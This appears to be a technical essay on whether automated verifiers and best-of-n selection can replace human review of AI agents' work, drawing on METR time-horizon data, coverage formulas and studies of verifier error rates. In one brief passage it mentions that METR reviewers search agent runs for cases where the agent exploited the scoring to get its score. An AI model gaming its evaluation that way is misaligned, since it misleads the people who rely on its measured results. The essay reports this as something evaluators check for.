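# Automated verifiers and best-of-n selection as substitutes for human review of AI agents

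## The gap between succeeding half the time and being dependable

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to open files and run programs, choosing each step based on the results of the last, until it has something to deliver. Agents can now finish some tasks that would take a skilled person a full working day, but not every time, and the recipient often cannot tell at a glance whether the result is right. The usual remedy is human review, in which a person reads the work before anyone relies on it. Automated verification with best-of-n selection is a proposed replacement for that review. The agent attempts the same task several times, a program or another model checks the attempts, and only one that passes is delivered.

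A web shop has a bug that charges sales tax twice whenever a customer changes the delivery address at checkout. A developer gives an agent the bug report and a copy of the code, and the agent finds the faulty function, edits it and returns a patch. Each complete attempt, from a fresh start to a delivered result, is a run. If half of all runs on this bug would produce a patch that fixes it, the agent's success rate on the bug, p, is 0.5. The developer can start seven independent runs, each on a clean copy of the code, and use a test that places an order, changes the address and checks the total. The test is a verifier, which is anything automatic that accepts, rejects or scores a finished run, from a few lines of test code to a second language model. Best-of-n selection means making n runs and delivering the one that the verifier accepts or scores highest. If the verifier accepts none of them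 (abstention), the bug goes back to a person (escalation). Under human review, a colleague would read the patch in every case, which takes time they could have spent on other work.

### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

An agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the usual way of expressing this is the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They paid skilled professionals to attempt software and research tasks against the clock, ran each AI agent about eight times on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to its success rate. A task of nine minutes might be to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation; one of eight hours, to make a trading simulator thirty times faster. The 50 percent horizon is the task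 length, in skilled-human working time, at which the fitted curve crosses 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80. In symbols, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h the 50 percent horizon and β the steepness of the decline. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80 percent horizon of h divided by 4^(1/β), so a shallow curve puts the two far apart.

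The horizon measures difficulty by the time a task would take a human, someone more like a new contractor than an employee who knows the project. The machine usually takes a fraction of that time.

Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. Later models have not closed the gap. For OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025), *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's values as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Alexander Barry's METR note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80 percent horizon of roughly 1 hour 10 minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated the 50 percent horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", and reports at the time gave its 80 percent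 horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 |

None of these numbers is precise. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carries a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few tasks of that length. The 80 percent values are sensitive to small changes in the data because a single slope has to fit both ends of the curve. Barry changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, then refitted the curve. Although this change could only be an improvement, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while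 the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. A few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though their doubling time hardly changed in any variation.

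METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks to the suite that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI to argue that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the benchmark figures. He also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

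### What happens at 99 percent

An 80 percent success rate is still a poor standard for work that nobody will read. In a note on the limits of the time horizon, a METR researcher observes that some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more. A 99 percent horizon would therefore be useful, but METR does not publish one. The same researcher estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length. METR's suite had about 230 tasks in total when Barry wrote, ranging in length from one second to more than twenty hours. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2 percent of them were broken, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would be measured as zero.

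In place of a measurement, we have a simple model. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake for each minute the task would take a human. The probability of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50 percent horizon is the half-life. For example, if an agent has a 0.958 probability of getting through each hour of a 16-hour task, its probability of completing the whole task is 0.958^16, or about one half. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so the same agent would have about a one in four chance of completing a 32-hour task.

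The horizon for any other success rate q follows directly. Under a constant hazard the probability of finishing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T50), where T50 is the 50 percent horizon. Setting this equal to q and solving for t gives

t = T50 × ln(q) / ln(0.5).

The 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. The 90 percent horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. If a system's 50 percent horizon is 16 hours, its 99 percent horizon is therefore about 14 minutes. Ord also calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99 percent horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50 percent horizon does.

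Ord offered the constant-hazard model as a rough fit to one suite of tasks, and the figures in the table above depart from it. Under a constant hazard, the 50 percent horizon would be 3.1 times the 80 percent horizon, but the ratio is larger for all four AI models. For Mythos Preview, a constant hazard would put the 80 percent horizon at at least 5 hours, but the reported figure is 3 hours 6 minutes.

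Ord has since withdrawn the hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepted another analyst's finding that a more flexible survival curve, the Weibull distribution, fits the same data better. Its second parameter, k, equals 1 when the hazard is constant and is below 1 when the hazard falls as the task proceeds. Estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6. An agent with k below 1 does better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than its 50 percent horizon, and worse on shorter ones. Because agents are highly reliable only on short tasks, their high-reliability horizons are shorter than the half-life model predicts. With k at 0.6, a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent corresponds to less than a minute at 99 percent. But METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and by Ord's comparison the Weibull's 99 percent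 horizon is a twentieth of the one METR's curve gives. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems right.

In a statistical reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, they found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Ord's 14 minutes falls in the middle of that range, where a small change in the estimated success rate changes the horizon a lot.

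Whether the hazard declines within a task is a separate dispute. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a horizon curve cannot settle it. Suppose that each task has a constant hazard, high for some tasks and low for others. The success curve averaged over many tasks will look as though the hazard were falling, because the hard tasks drop out early and leave the easy ones. Zhao then used METR's records of repeated runs, which hold more information than the averages, and found no evidence of a declining hazard. For five leading models in the older of METR's two data releases, the results pointed towards a rising hazard; in the newer release, they depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao stresses that all of this rests on assumptions the data cannot verify. The dispute concerns the cause of the measured gap between 50 and 80 percent, not its size. The cause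 matters to anyone who hopes to close the gap by trying again, because another run helps if the agent was unlucky but not if the task is beyond its ability.

### The simple argument for replacing the reviewer

Suppose that it is all luck. An agent has a success rate of 0.5 on a task, and each run is like the toss of a fair coin. Seven runs all fail with probability 0.5^7, which is 1 in 128. The chance that at least one of the seven is correct, known as coverage, is therefore 99.2 percent. In general

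coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n,

so that three runs are enough for 99 percent when p is 0.8, and 21 are needed when p is 0.2. Add a perfect verifier, one that accepts every correct run and rejects every wrong one, and the user receives a correct result 99.2 percent of the time. In the remaining cases the verifier accepts nothing, and the user at least knows that the task is still open. Nobody has had to read anything.

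Under Ord's original model, an agent that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks can reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Seven runs and a perfect verifier would raise that limit to 16 hours, about seventy times as long, for seven times the computing plus the cost of the checks. Waiting for better models to do the same in a single run would take about four years at Ord's pace of improvement, or about two if horizons double every four months, the rate Newsroom America reports. The runs can happen in parallel, so the user need not wait seven times as long. These advantages make buying computing an attractive alternative to employing reviewers.

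The argument assumes that the runs can be repeated, that their failures are independent, and that the verifier is right.

Repetition causes no problems for the web shop, because each run has its own copy of the code and six of the seven copies are discarded. But when an agent negotiates with a supplier or moves a live database to a new server, the first attempt changes the conditions in which a second would start. An agent can repeat such work only in a rehearsal, which has to resemble the real task.

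Runs are independent if failing one doesn't change the chance of failing the next. If the bug report is ambiguous and the agent always misreads it, all seven runs will make the same mistake. An agent that always solved half of the tasks and never solved the other half would also average 50 percent, and more runs wouldn't help it solve any others. Judging by METR's data on GPT-5, real agents fall somewhere between this extreme and a coin flip, where every run at every task has an independent 50 percent chance of success.

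Picking one of the seven patches at random gives a working one half the time, the same as a single run, so all of the improvement has to come from the verifier. On average three or four of the seven patches will be wrong, and the verifier has to catch all of them. If its test changes the address only once, it will accept a patch that fails when the customer changes it twice.

METR's own evaluations are a close to ideal setting for automated verification. The tasks are self-contained, and the designers chose them so that a program can score the result. METR runs each task six times independently and scores the runs automatically. Its staff still search the runs, with language models, keyword searches and by hand, for cases in which the agent got its score by exploiting the scoring. Several human reviewers then check the cases they find before METR publishes a number.

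## Repeated runs and the chance that one of them works

The coverage formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, applies to one task at a time, because p is the success rate on that task. Published success rates are averages over many tasks, and putting an average into the formula overstates coverage unless all the tasks are equally hard.

When tasks differ in difficulty, using their average success rate always overestimates the chance that at least one of n > 1 runs works. The chance that every run fails, (1 − p)^n, is a convex function of the success rate p, so its average across tasks is higher than its value at the average p. Extra runs help less than the average suggests because they are mostly unnecessary on easy tasks and mostly fail on hard ones.

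### Three sets of tasks with the same average

Suppose an agent has an average success rate of 50 percent on each of three sets of tasks. In the first set, its success rate is 50 percent on every task. In the second, it is 90 percent on half of the tasks and 10 percent on the other half. In the third, the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Runs per task | All tasks at 0.5 | Half at 0.9, half at 0.1 | Half at 1, half at 0 |
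|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 63.5% | 50% |
| 7 | 99.2% | 76.1% | 50% |
| 21 | over 99.99% | 94.5% | 50% |
| 38 | over 99.99% | 99.1% | 50% |

With seven runs per task in the second set, the agent is almost certain to solve each easy task at least once, but it has only a 52 percent chance of solving each hard one. Reaching 99 percent across the whole set takes 38 runs per task.

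Telling the three sets apart requires at least two runs per task. Two runs on the same task agree, both right or both wrong, half the time in the first set, 82 percent of the time in the second, and always in the third. Anyone who plans to rely on repeated runs can measure this agreement rate on a sample of old tasks with known answers.

The spread also makes success less likely after each failure. In the second set, an agent that has failed a task once has an 18 percent chance of solving it on the next run, and 11 percent after two failures, because a task it has already failed is probably one of the hard ones. In the first set, the chance stays at 50 percent however many times the agent fails.

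### Coverage in practice

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) began the systematic study of repeated runs in *Large Language Monkeys*, which had language models attempt each of a set of mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times. They also gave an agent using the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from software projects. The agent solved 15.9 percent of the tasks with one attempt at each, and 56 percent with at least one of its 250 attempts.

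To estimate coverage at k runs, they made a larger number of runs, N, counted the correct ones, c, and worked out what share of all possible selections of k runs would contain at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k).

If three of ten runs are correct, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain no correct run, so the estimated coverage at five runs is 1 − 21/252, or 92 percent. Putting the observed 30 percent into the coverage formula, 1 − (1 − p)^5, gives 83 percent. This second method underestimates coverage on average because the formula is concave in p, so random error in measuring p lowers the average estimate.

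Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of coverage often follows a power law in the number of attempts, k, with log(coverage) ≈ a·k^b, though some of their curves fit it poorly. On MATH, a set of mathematics word problems, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 82.9 percent coverage with 100 attempts and 98.44 percent with 10,000. The hundredfold increase in attempts cut the unsolved share by a factor of 11. If the problems had all been equally hard, it would have fallen from 0.171 to 0.171^100, which is effectively zero.

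Coverage grows slowly even though the chance that any single problem stays unsolved falls exponentially with the number of runs. After n runs, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/n, so progress depends on how many such problems the set contains. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that if the density of success rates p near zero behaves like p^(α−1), the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to n^(−α). The paper also reanalyzes the Llama attempts at MATH. The model's average success rate is 27 percent, which would mean 96 percent coverage at ten tries if the problems were equally hard. Its measured rates on the individual problems give 61 percent coverage, and it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

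Newer agents start from much higher success rates, but the same gap remains. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran an agent using GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, eight times on each of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, a paper mainly about scoring runs with a language model, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 five times on each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long command-line jobs. The last column below shows what the coverage formula would give if every task had the average success rate.

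| Agent and benchmark | One run | Measured coverage | If all tasks were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 27% | 61% (10 runs) | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 79.0% (8 runs) | 99.99% |
| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench V2 | 83.1% | 92.1% (5 runs) | 99.99% |

Running GPT-5.5 five times recovered about half of a single run's failures, and running GPT-5.4 nano eight times recovered about a third. These gains are useful but well short of 99 percent, and they depend on something picking out the correct run whenever there is one.

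More runs of GPT-5.4 nano would not have helped much. Going from eight to sixteen moved coverage from 79.0 to 79.2 percent. Sunkaraneni and colleagues split the unsolved share after k runs into two parts,

unsolved share = B + R_k,

where R_k comes from tasks the agent can solve but happened not to, and B from tasks on which its success rate is zero. R_k shrinks towards nothing as k grows, while B is a floor. A plateau does not measure B exactly, since an agent that solves a task once in 200 attempts looks much the same after sixteen as one that never will. It does put an upper limit on it. Their selection system, which had to choose a patch without seeing the hidden tests, solved 76.4 percent of the tasks. For 89 percent of the tasks it missed, none of the eight patches was correct, so a better verifier would have had nothing to find.

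### Using more than one model

When Kwok and colleagues pooled the runs of every system on the Terminal-Bench V2 leaderboard, coverage rose to 98.9 percent. Almost every task on the benchmark was solved by at least one agent, which is a reason to consider dividing the runs among several models instead of giving them all to the best one.

Whether this works depends on where the models fail. Iyengar derives the condition for two models, A and B, that share a fixed number of runs N under a perfect verifier. Giving some of A's runs to B raises coverage if and only if

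E[w · log(1 − p_B)] < E[w · log(1 − p_A)], with w = (1 − p_A)^N.

Here p_A and p_B are the two models' success rates on a task, and E is the average over tasks. The weight w is the probability that N runs of A all fail, so tasks that A solves easily hardly count. B therefore has to be better than A on the tasks that A tends to leave unsolved.

Adding runs of a second model can raise coverage, the chance that at least one run succeeds, even if that model is much worse overall. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on half the tasks and 10 percent of the time on the other half reaches 78 percent coverage with eight runs. Replacing four of those runs with runs of a second model that succeeds 20 percent of the time on every task raises coverage to 87 percent. If the second model instead succeeded 10 percent of the time on the first half and 90 percent on the other, coverage would be 99.99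 percent. If it had the same success rate as the first model on every task, coverage would stay at 78 percent.

Real models tend to fail on the same problems. On MATH, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the per-problem solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, a model from a different company. On 38 of the 128 problems, both models succeed less than 5 percent of the time. Mixing the two adds 1.6 points, compared with the 5 it would add if their failures were independent. Agents show the same pattern. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 have not been solved by any of the 175 systems with public results, and 67 have been solved by fewer than 5 percent of those systems. Kwok and colleagues took one run each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 on the same benchmark. The runs solve 76.1 percent of the issues on average, and at least one run solves 84.4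 percent. If the issues were equally hard and the failures independent, the second figure would be 98.6 percent. Running any one of the models three times would also have produced some of the gain over the average.

Luck is easy to mistake for specialisation. Two identical agents with one run each will seem to solve different tasks, because each gets lucky on different ones. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) measured this effect in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*. They trained five versions of one vision-language model that differed only in the random seed, and collected 16 answers from each to 240 geometry problems. They then counted the problems on which a version was right at least 10 percent of the time. Choosing the best version for each problem appeared to raise that share by 11.3 points over the best single version. But when they shuffled the recorded answers among the five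 versions, which removes any real specialisation, the apparent gain was still 9.6 points. Versions trained more heavily on different data did specialise, and the shuffling test detected it. The test needs only stored results, so it is worth running before paying for a second model. The 98.9 percent on Terminal-Bench V2 has not been checked this way, and part of it must come from the number of runs.

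### Runs that leave nothing behind

So far, each run has started from the same state. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) includes this condition in its definition of a clean restart, which restores the original state of the task before the agent makes a fresh attempt. Clearing the agent's memory while keeping its edits is a different intervention. A second run that inherits a half-finished repair may have an easier or harder task than the first, and the coverage formula no longer applies.

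A software project is quick to copy, but the copy has to be complete. Besides editing source files, agents install packages, leave build files behind and change hidden settings. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, point out that common workarounds, such as stashing changes in git or taking snapshots of individual files, miss some of these changes. Runs on one machine can also interfere with each other, as when one run's test program shuts down another's. Wang and Zheng's file system, BranchFS, gives each run its own view of the project and stores only the files that the run changes. Creating a view takes less than 350 microseconds, regardless of the project's size. When one run commits its changes, the other runs' views become invalid because they are based on an outdated version of the project.

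Databases can branch in a similar way. According to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), agents using the database service Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back changes 50 times as often.

*DeltaBox* (2026), a system for saving and restoring the state of an agent's sandbox, does not undo changes on a remote server. After a rollback, the agent can safely repeat a package download, but a write to an external database remains. Best-of-n selection is therefore unsuitable for sending emails, making payments or changing a live database, because all seven runs will have taken the action before a verifier compares them.

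*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a holiday. It reserves a flight that it can cancel for a full refund and a hotel that charges a cancellation fee, rents a car, and sends the customer a confirmation email that cannot be recalled. The software makes the reservations immediately and cancels them if the run is not selected. It holds the email back, reports to the agent that the message is queued, and sends it only if the run is selected. In a test, the software sent all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that should not have. The method works only if someone has classified every action correctly and the agent cannot bypass the software.

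Cancelling afterwards is the weaker of the two methods. Seven runs would make seven hotel reservations and incur up to six cancellation fees, and the hotel would see all seven. If only one room is left, the first run to reserve it makes the others fail, so the runs are no longer independent.

Drafting several versions of an action and carrying out only the selected one avoids this, as long as the rest of the task doesn't depend on the response. An agent can write seven opening offers to a supplier and send the best one, but it can't conduct seven full negotiations this way, because its second message depends on the supplier's reply to the first. It could choose among seven drafts at every turn, but then the verifier has to judge each message without knowing how the negotiation will end. Simulating the supplier would allow complete runs, but the run that works best on the simulation might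 not work best on the real supplier.

Rehearsal on a staging copy, a duplicate of the live system used for testing, has a related weakness. Seven runs can each write a script to move a database to a new server, and a verifier can test each script on a copy. The selected script then runs once on the live database, where customers have been adding records since the copy was made. Mohammadi and colleagues' software cancels a waiting run if data the run has read changes in the meantime. This prevents the run from acting on old data, but the work has to start again.

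Some winning runs also end in several external actions, and no software on the agent's side can guarantee that either all of them happen or none do. For example, if a run has to make a payment and file a document with another organisation, the payment may go through and the filing fail. *Cordon* (2026), another design of this kind, therefore guarantees rollback only for local state. Once an external action has gone out, the system can only record it and, where possible, compensate for it.

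Few agent systems have a way to roll back changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and keep a memory, found one in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

### All at once or one after another

Seven parallel runs take as long as the slowest of them and always use seven runs' worth of computing. The alternative is to make one run, check it, and start another only if the verifier rejects it. With a perfect verifier, coverage is the same, and the expected number of runs is

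(1 − (1 − p)^n) / p,

which for p = 0.5 and a limit of seven comes to just under two. An unlucky task still takes seven times as long as a single run. A compromise, which Wang and Zheng include in their software library, is to begin with one run and start several in parallel if it fails. With one run followed by six, a task at p = 0.5 uses four runs on average and never takes longer than two.

The saving is smaller on real tasks because the hard ones use all the allowed runs. For the set where half the tasks have a success rate of 0.9 and half have a rate of 0.1, the average is 3.2 runs per task. In Iyengar's simulations, based on measured success rates on competitive programming problems, stopping at the first accepted program saved between 5 and 25 percent of the budget. None of the models ever solved most of those problems. Using the saved budget on problems that didn't yet have an accepted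 program raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

Running attempts one at a time and stopping at the first success suits a verifier that gives a plain yes or no. A verifier that ranks runs by score needs several runs to compare, which favours running them in parallel. Sequential runs also need only one copy of the environment, provided that it resets properly, and they let the agent read why the previous attempt failed. If the agent does so, its runs are no longer independent. The explanation may help the agent find a better approach, or it may keep the agent working on an idea that was wrong from the start.

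With a fixed budget of steps, there is a further choice between many short runs and a few long ones. Let F(t) be the probability that a run succeeds within t steps. Jain and Vedam show that if a budget of B steps allows q runs of c steps each, with r steps left over for a last attempt, the probability of success is

1 − (1 − F(c))^q × (1 − F(r)).

Suppose the budget is 30 steps, and an agent has a 40 percent chance of succeeding within the first ten steps of a run but never succeeds after that. At least one of three independent ten-step runs will then succeed 78 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a single 30-step run. If the agent instead has a 10 percent chance of succeeding within ten steps and a 50 percent chance within 30, the three short runs give 27 percent and the long run gives 50. The best cutoff therefore depends on the task, and it's impossible to tell which kind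 of task it is just because a run hasn't succeeded yet.

Jain and Vedam tested restarts on 19 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Restarting after 16 of 30 steps appeared to raise one model's success rate by 2.29 points, but the whole gain came from one failed attempt on one issue. For a second model, restarting lowered the success rate by 42.29 points. Jain and Vedam also compared restarting with continuing on each issue at six points during the runs, but none of the 103 comparisons had enough data to tell which was better.

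## Selecting a run and the limit set by verifier errors

The user receives only one run, so even when coverage is high, the system still has to pick a correct one. It can deliver any run that the verifier accepts, or the run with the highest score. If runs end in a short answer, such as a number, it can also deliver the most common answer. When selection is imperfect, the success rate under any of these rules levels off below coverage, no matter how many more runs the agent makes.

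For a verifier that accepts or rejects runs, the true-accept rate, t, is the share of correct runs it accepts, and the false-accept rate, f, is the share of wrong runs it accepts. The web shop's test changes the address only once, so f is 0.1 if one wrong patch in ten fails only on a second change. If the test also rejects one working patch in ten, perhaps because those patches round the tax differently, t is 0.9.

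### Delivering any accepted run

On a task with success rate p, the verifier receives a correct run and accepts it with probability a = tp. It receives a wrong run and accepts it with probability f(1 − p). The total probability that it accepts a run is therefore

s = tp + f(1 − p),

and an accepted run is correct with probability a/s. This is the verifier's precision, the reliability a user gets when nobody reviews the work. The verifier accepts at least one of n independent runs with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. Multiplying the two gives

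delivered success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

Iyengar proves this formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted runs. Taking the first accepted run gives the same result. As n grows, the second factor approaches 1 and delivered success levels off at a/s. The table uses p = 0.5 and t = 0.9.

| False-accept rate f | 1 run | 3 runs | 7 runs | 20 runs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
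| 0 | 45% | 83.4% | 98.5% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 45% | 82.9% | 97.5% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 78.8% | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 70.2% | 74.9% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

With a single run, the verifier lowers the share of correct results from 50 to 45 percent, because it rejects some working patches and there is no other run to replace them. Iyengar found the same effect with a software agent and a language model that scored its patches. When the agent had only one run, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 cut the share of solved issues from 32.5 to 25.1 percent.

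False accepts have little effect when there are few runs. Another of Iyengar's results shows that they lower delivered success by at most n × f(1 − p), which is 1.5 points for three runs at f = 0.01. With more runs, false accepts set the limit on delivered success, and at f = 0.1, seven runs are already within a point of that limit.

The process can fail by delivering a wrong result or by abstaining, and a wrong delivery is worse because it looks exactly like a correct one. With seven runs at f = 0.1, the process ends in a wrong delivery 9.9 percent of the time and in abstention 0.8 percent of the time. At f = 0.01, the figures are 1.1 and 1.4 percent.

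### The ratio of true to false accepts

For a precision of at least 99 percent, tp must be at least 99 times f(1 − p). Rearranging gives the requirement

t/f ≥ 99(1 − p)/p.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states the general rule that acceptance by the verifier multiplies the odds of correctness by t/f. A precision of 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1. To reach it, t/f must be 99 if the agent succeeds half the time, which is even odds, but only 11 if the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1.

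| Success rate p | Required t/f | Highest f allowed if t = 0.9 | Precision if t = 0.9 and f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 | 8.2% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99 | 0.91% | 98.9% |
| 0.1 | 891 | 0.10% | 90.9% |
| 0.01 | 9,801 | 0.009% | 47.6% |

Almost all of the improvement has to come from lowering f. Raising t from 0.9 to a perfect 1 increases the ratio by only a ninth, while halving f doubles it. A verifier can reject most correct runs and still reach high precision if it accepts very few wrong ones. With t at 0.3 and f at 0.003, the ratio is 100 and the precision is just over 99 percent at p = 0.5. This takes more computing, because the system would need about 6.6 runs on average to get one acceptance, and 28 runs would still leave a 1 percent chance of abstention.

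Delivering a correct result 99 percent of the time is harder than reaching 99 percent precision, because abstentions count as failures. At p = 0.5 and t = 0.9, it takes nine runs and an f of 0.5 percent, compared with seven runs in the simple argument, which assumed a perfect verifier.

Combining verifiers can raise the ratio quickly if their errors are independent. If two such verifiers each have a t of 0.9 and an f of 0.1, requiring both to accept multiplies the odds by 81 and raises precision at p = 0.5 from 90 percent with one verifier to 98.8 percent. Aksu shows that the number of such verifiers needed grows only with the logarithm of the target odds. However, several AI judges often accept the same wrong answers, so combining them can help less than this calculation suggests.

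### False accepts gather on the hardest tasks

The same verifier has a precision of 99.9 percent on tasks the agent nearly always solves and 91 percent on tasks the agent solves one time in ten. The verifier's error rates are the same in both cases. Precision is lower on hard tasks because far more of the runs are wrong, so wrong runs make up a larger share of those the verifier accepts.

Extra runs make the imbalance worse. In the previous section's set of tasks, the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time on one half and 10 percent on the other, with t at 0.9 and f at 0.01. With one run per task, 98.9 percent of the delivered results are correct. This falls to 96.8 percent with seven runs per task and 95.4 percent with unlimited runs. The precision on each task stays the same, but hard tasks make up a larger share of deliveries, because the easy tasks get an accepted run almost at once and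 further runs mostly add deliveries on the hard ones. With seven runs, 97 percent of all wrong deliveries come from the hard half.

On a task the agent can never solve, any result that passes the verifier is wrong. If the verifier accepts 1 percent of wrong results (f = 0.01), the chance of delivering one is 6.8 percent with seven runs and 39.5 percent with fifty. A system that keeps trying until something passes will therefore do the most damage on tasks the agent cannot solve.

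*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) considers how to share a budget of runs among many tasks, assuming a perfect verifier. If a single run solves a task with probability p, and k runs are already planned, one more run adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of solving it. For a given k, this gain is highest at p = 1/(k + 1) and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1, so the best plan gives no runs to tasks the model has almost no chance of solving. Among 221 papers on dividing computing between tasks, Bae counted at least 13 that give the most attempts to the hardest tasks. This approach is close to optimal when the model solves most of the tasks, but on hard sets it captures at most 13 percent of the possible gain.

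Giving up on the right tasks requires a way to identify them. On the hardest set, Bae used a related model's past results on the same problems to direct the attempts, and the share solved rose from 14 to 27 percent. The gain remained when the verifier rejected 20 percent of correct answers, but nearly disappeared when it accepted 5 percent of wrong ones. Where correct answers are rare, a verifier that accepts 5 percent of wrong answers can accept more wrong answers than correct ones.

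### Weak tests and strong tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this limit on real programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024; ICLR 2026). They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems with a few tests per problem, and the extended versions HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. The original tests served as the verifier and the extended tests as the truth, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was a false accept. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

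The data include at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval+ for most models, and at least 50 on MBPP+ for all models. With unlimited runs, a model's success rate levels off at its precision, the share of its programs passing the verifier that are correct. If a stronger model's single-run success rate is higher than a weaker model's precision, the weaker model can't catch up with any number of runs. For several models, this limit was below GPT-4o's single-run success rate.

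Coding problems with poor tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ problems and 128 of 321 MBPP+ problems, fewer than 90 percent of passing programs were correct. The tests in the study were also unusually lenient because Stroebl and colleagues excluded problems whose original tests rejected correct programs. As a result, t was 1 and all the errors were false accepts.

They then asked how many runs are worth making when a wrong delivery does harm. A correct delivery earned 1 point, an abstention earned nothing, and a wrong delivery lost a set number of points. They assumed computing was free. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of runs was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted.

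A simple mathematical model in the paper's appendix explains why the best number of runs is so low. It divides tasks into easy and hard, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. Llama succeeds 87 percent of the time on the easy tasks, which make up 58 percent of the set, and 13 percent of the time on the hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and 25 percent of the wrong ones. If the system stops at the first program the tests accept, its chances of stopping at each run are as follows.

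| Run | Stops with a correct program | Stops with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

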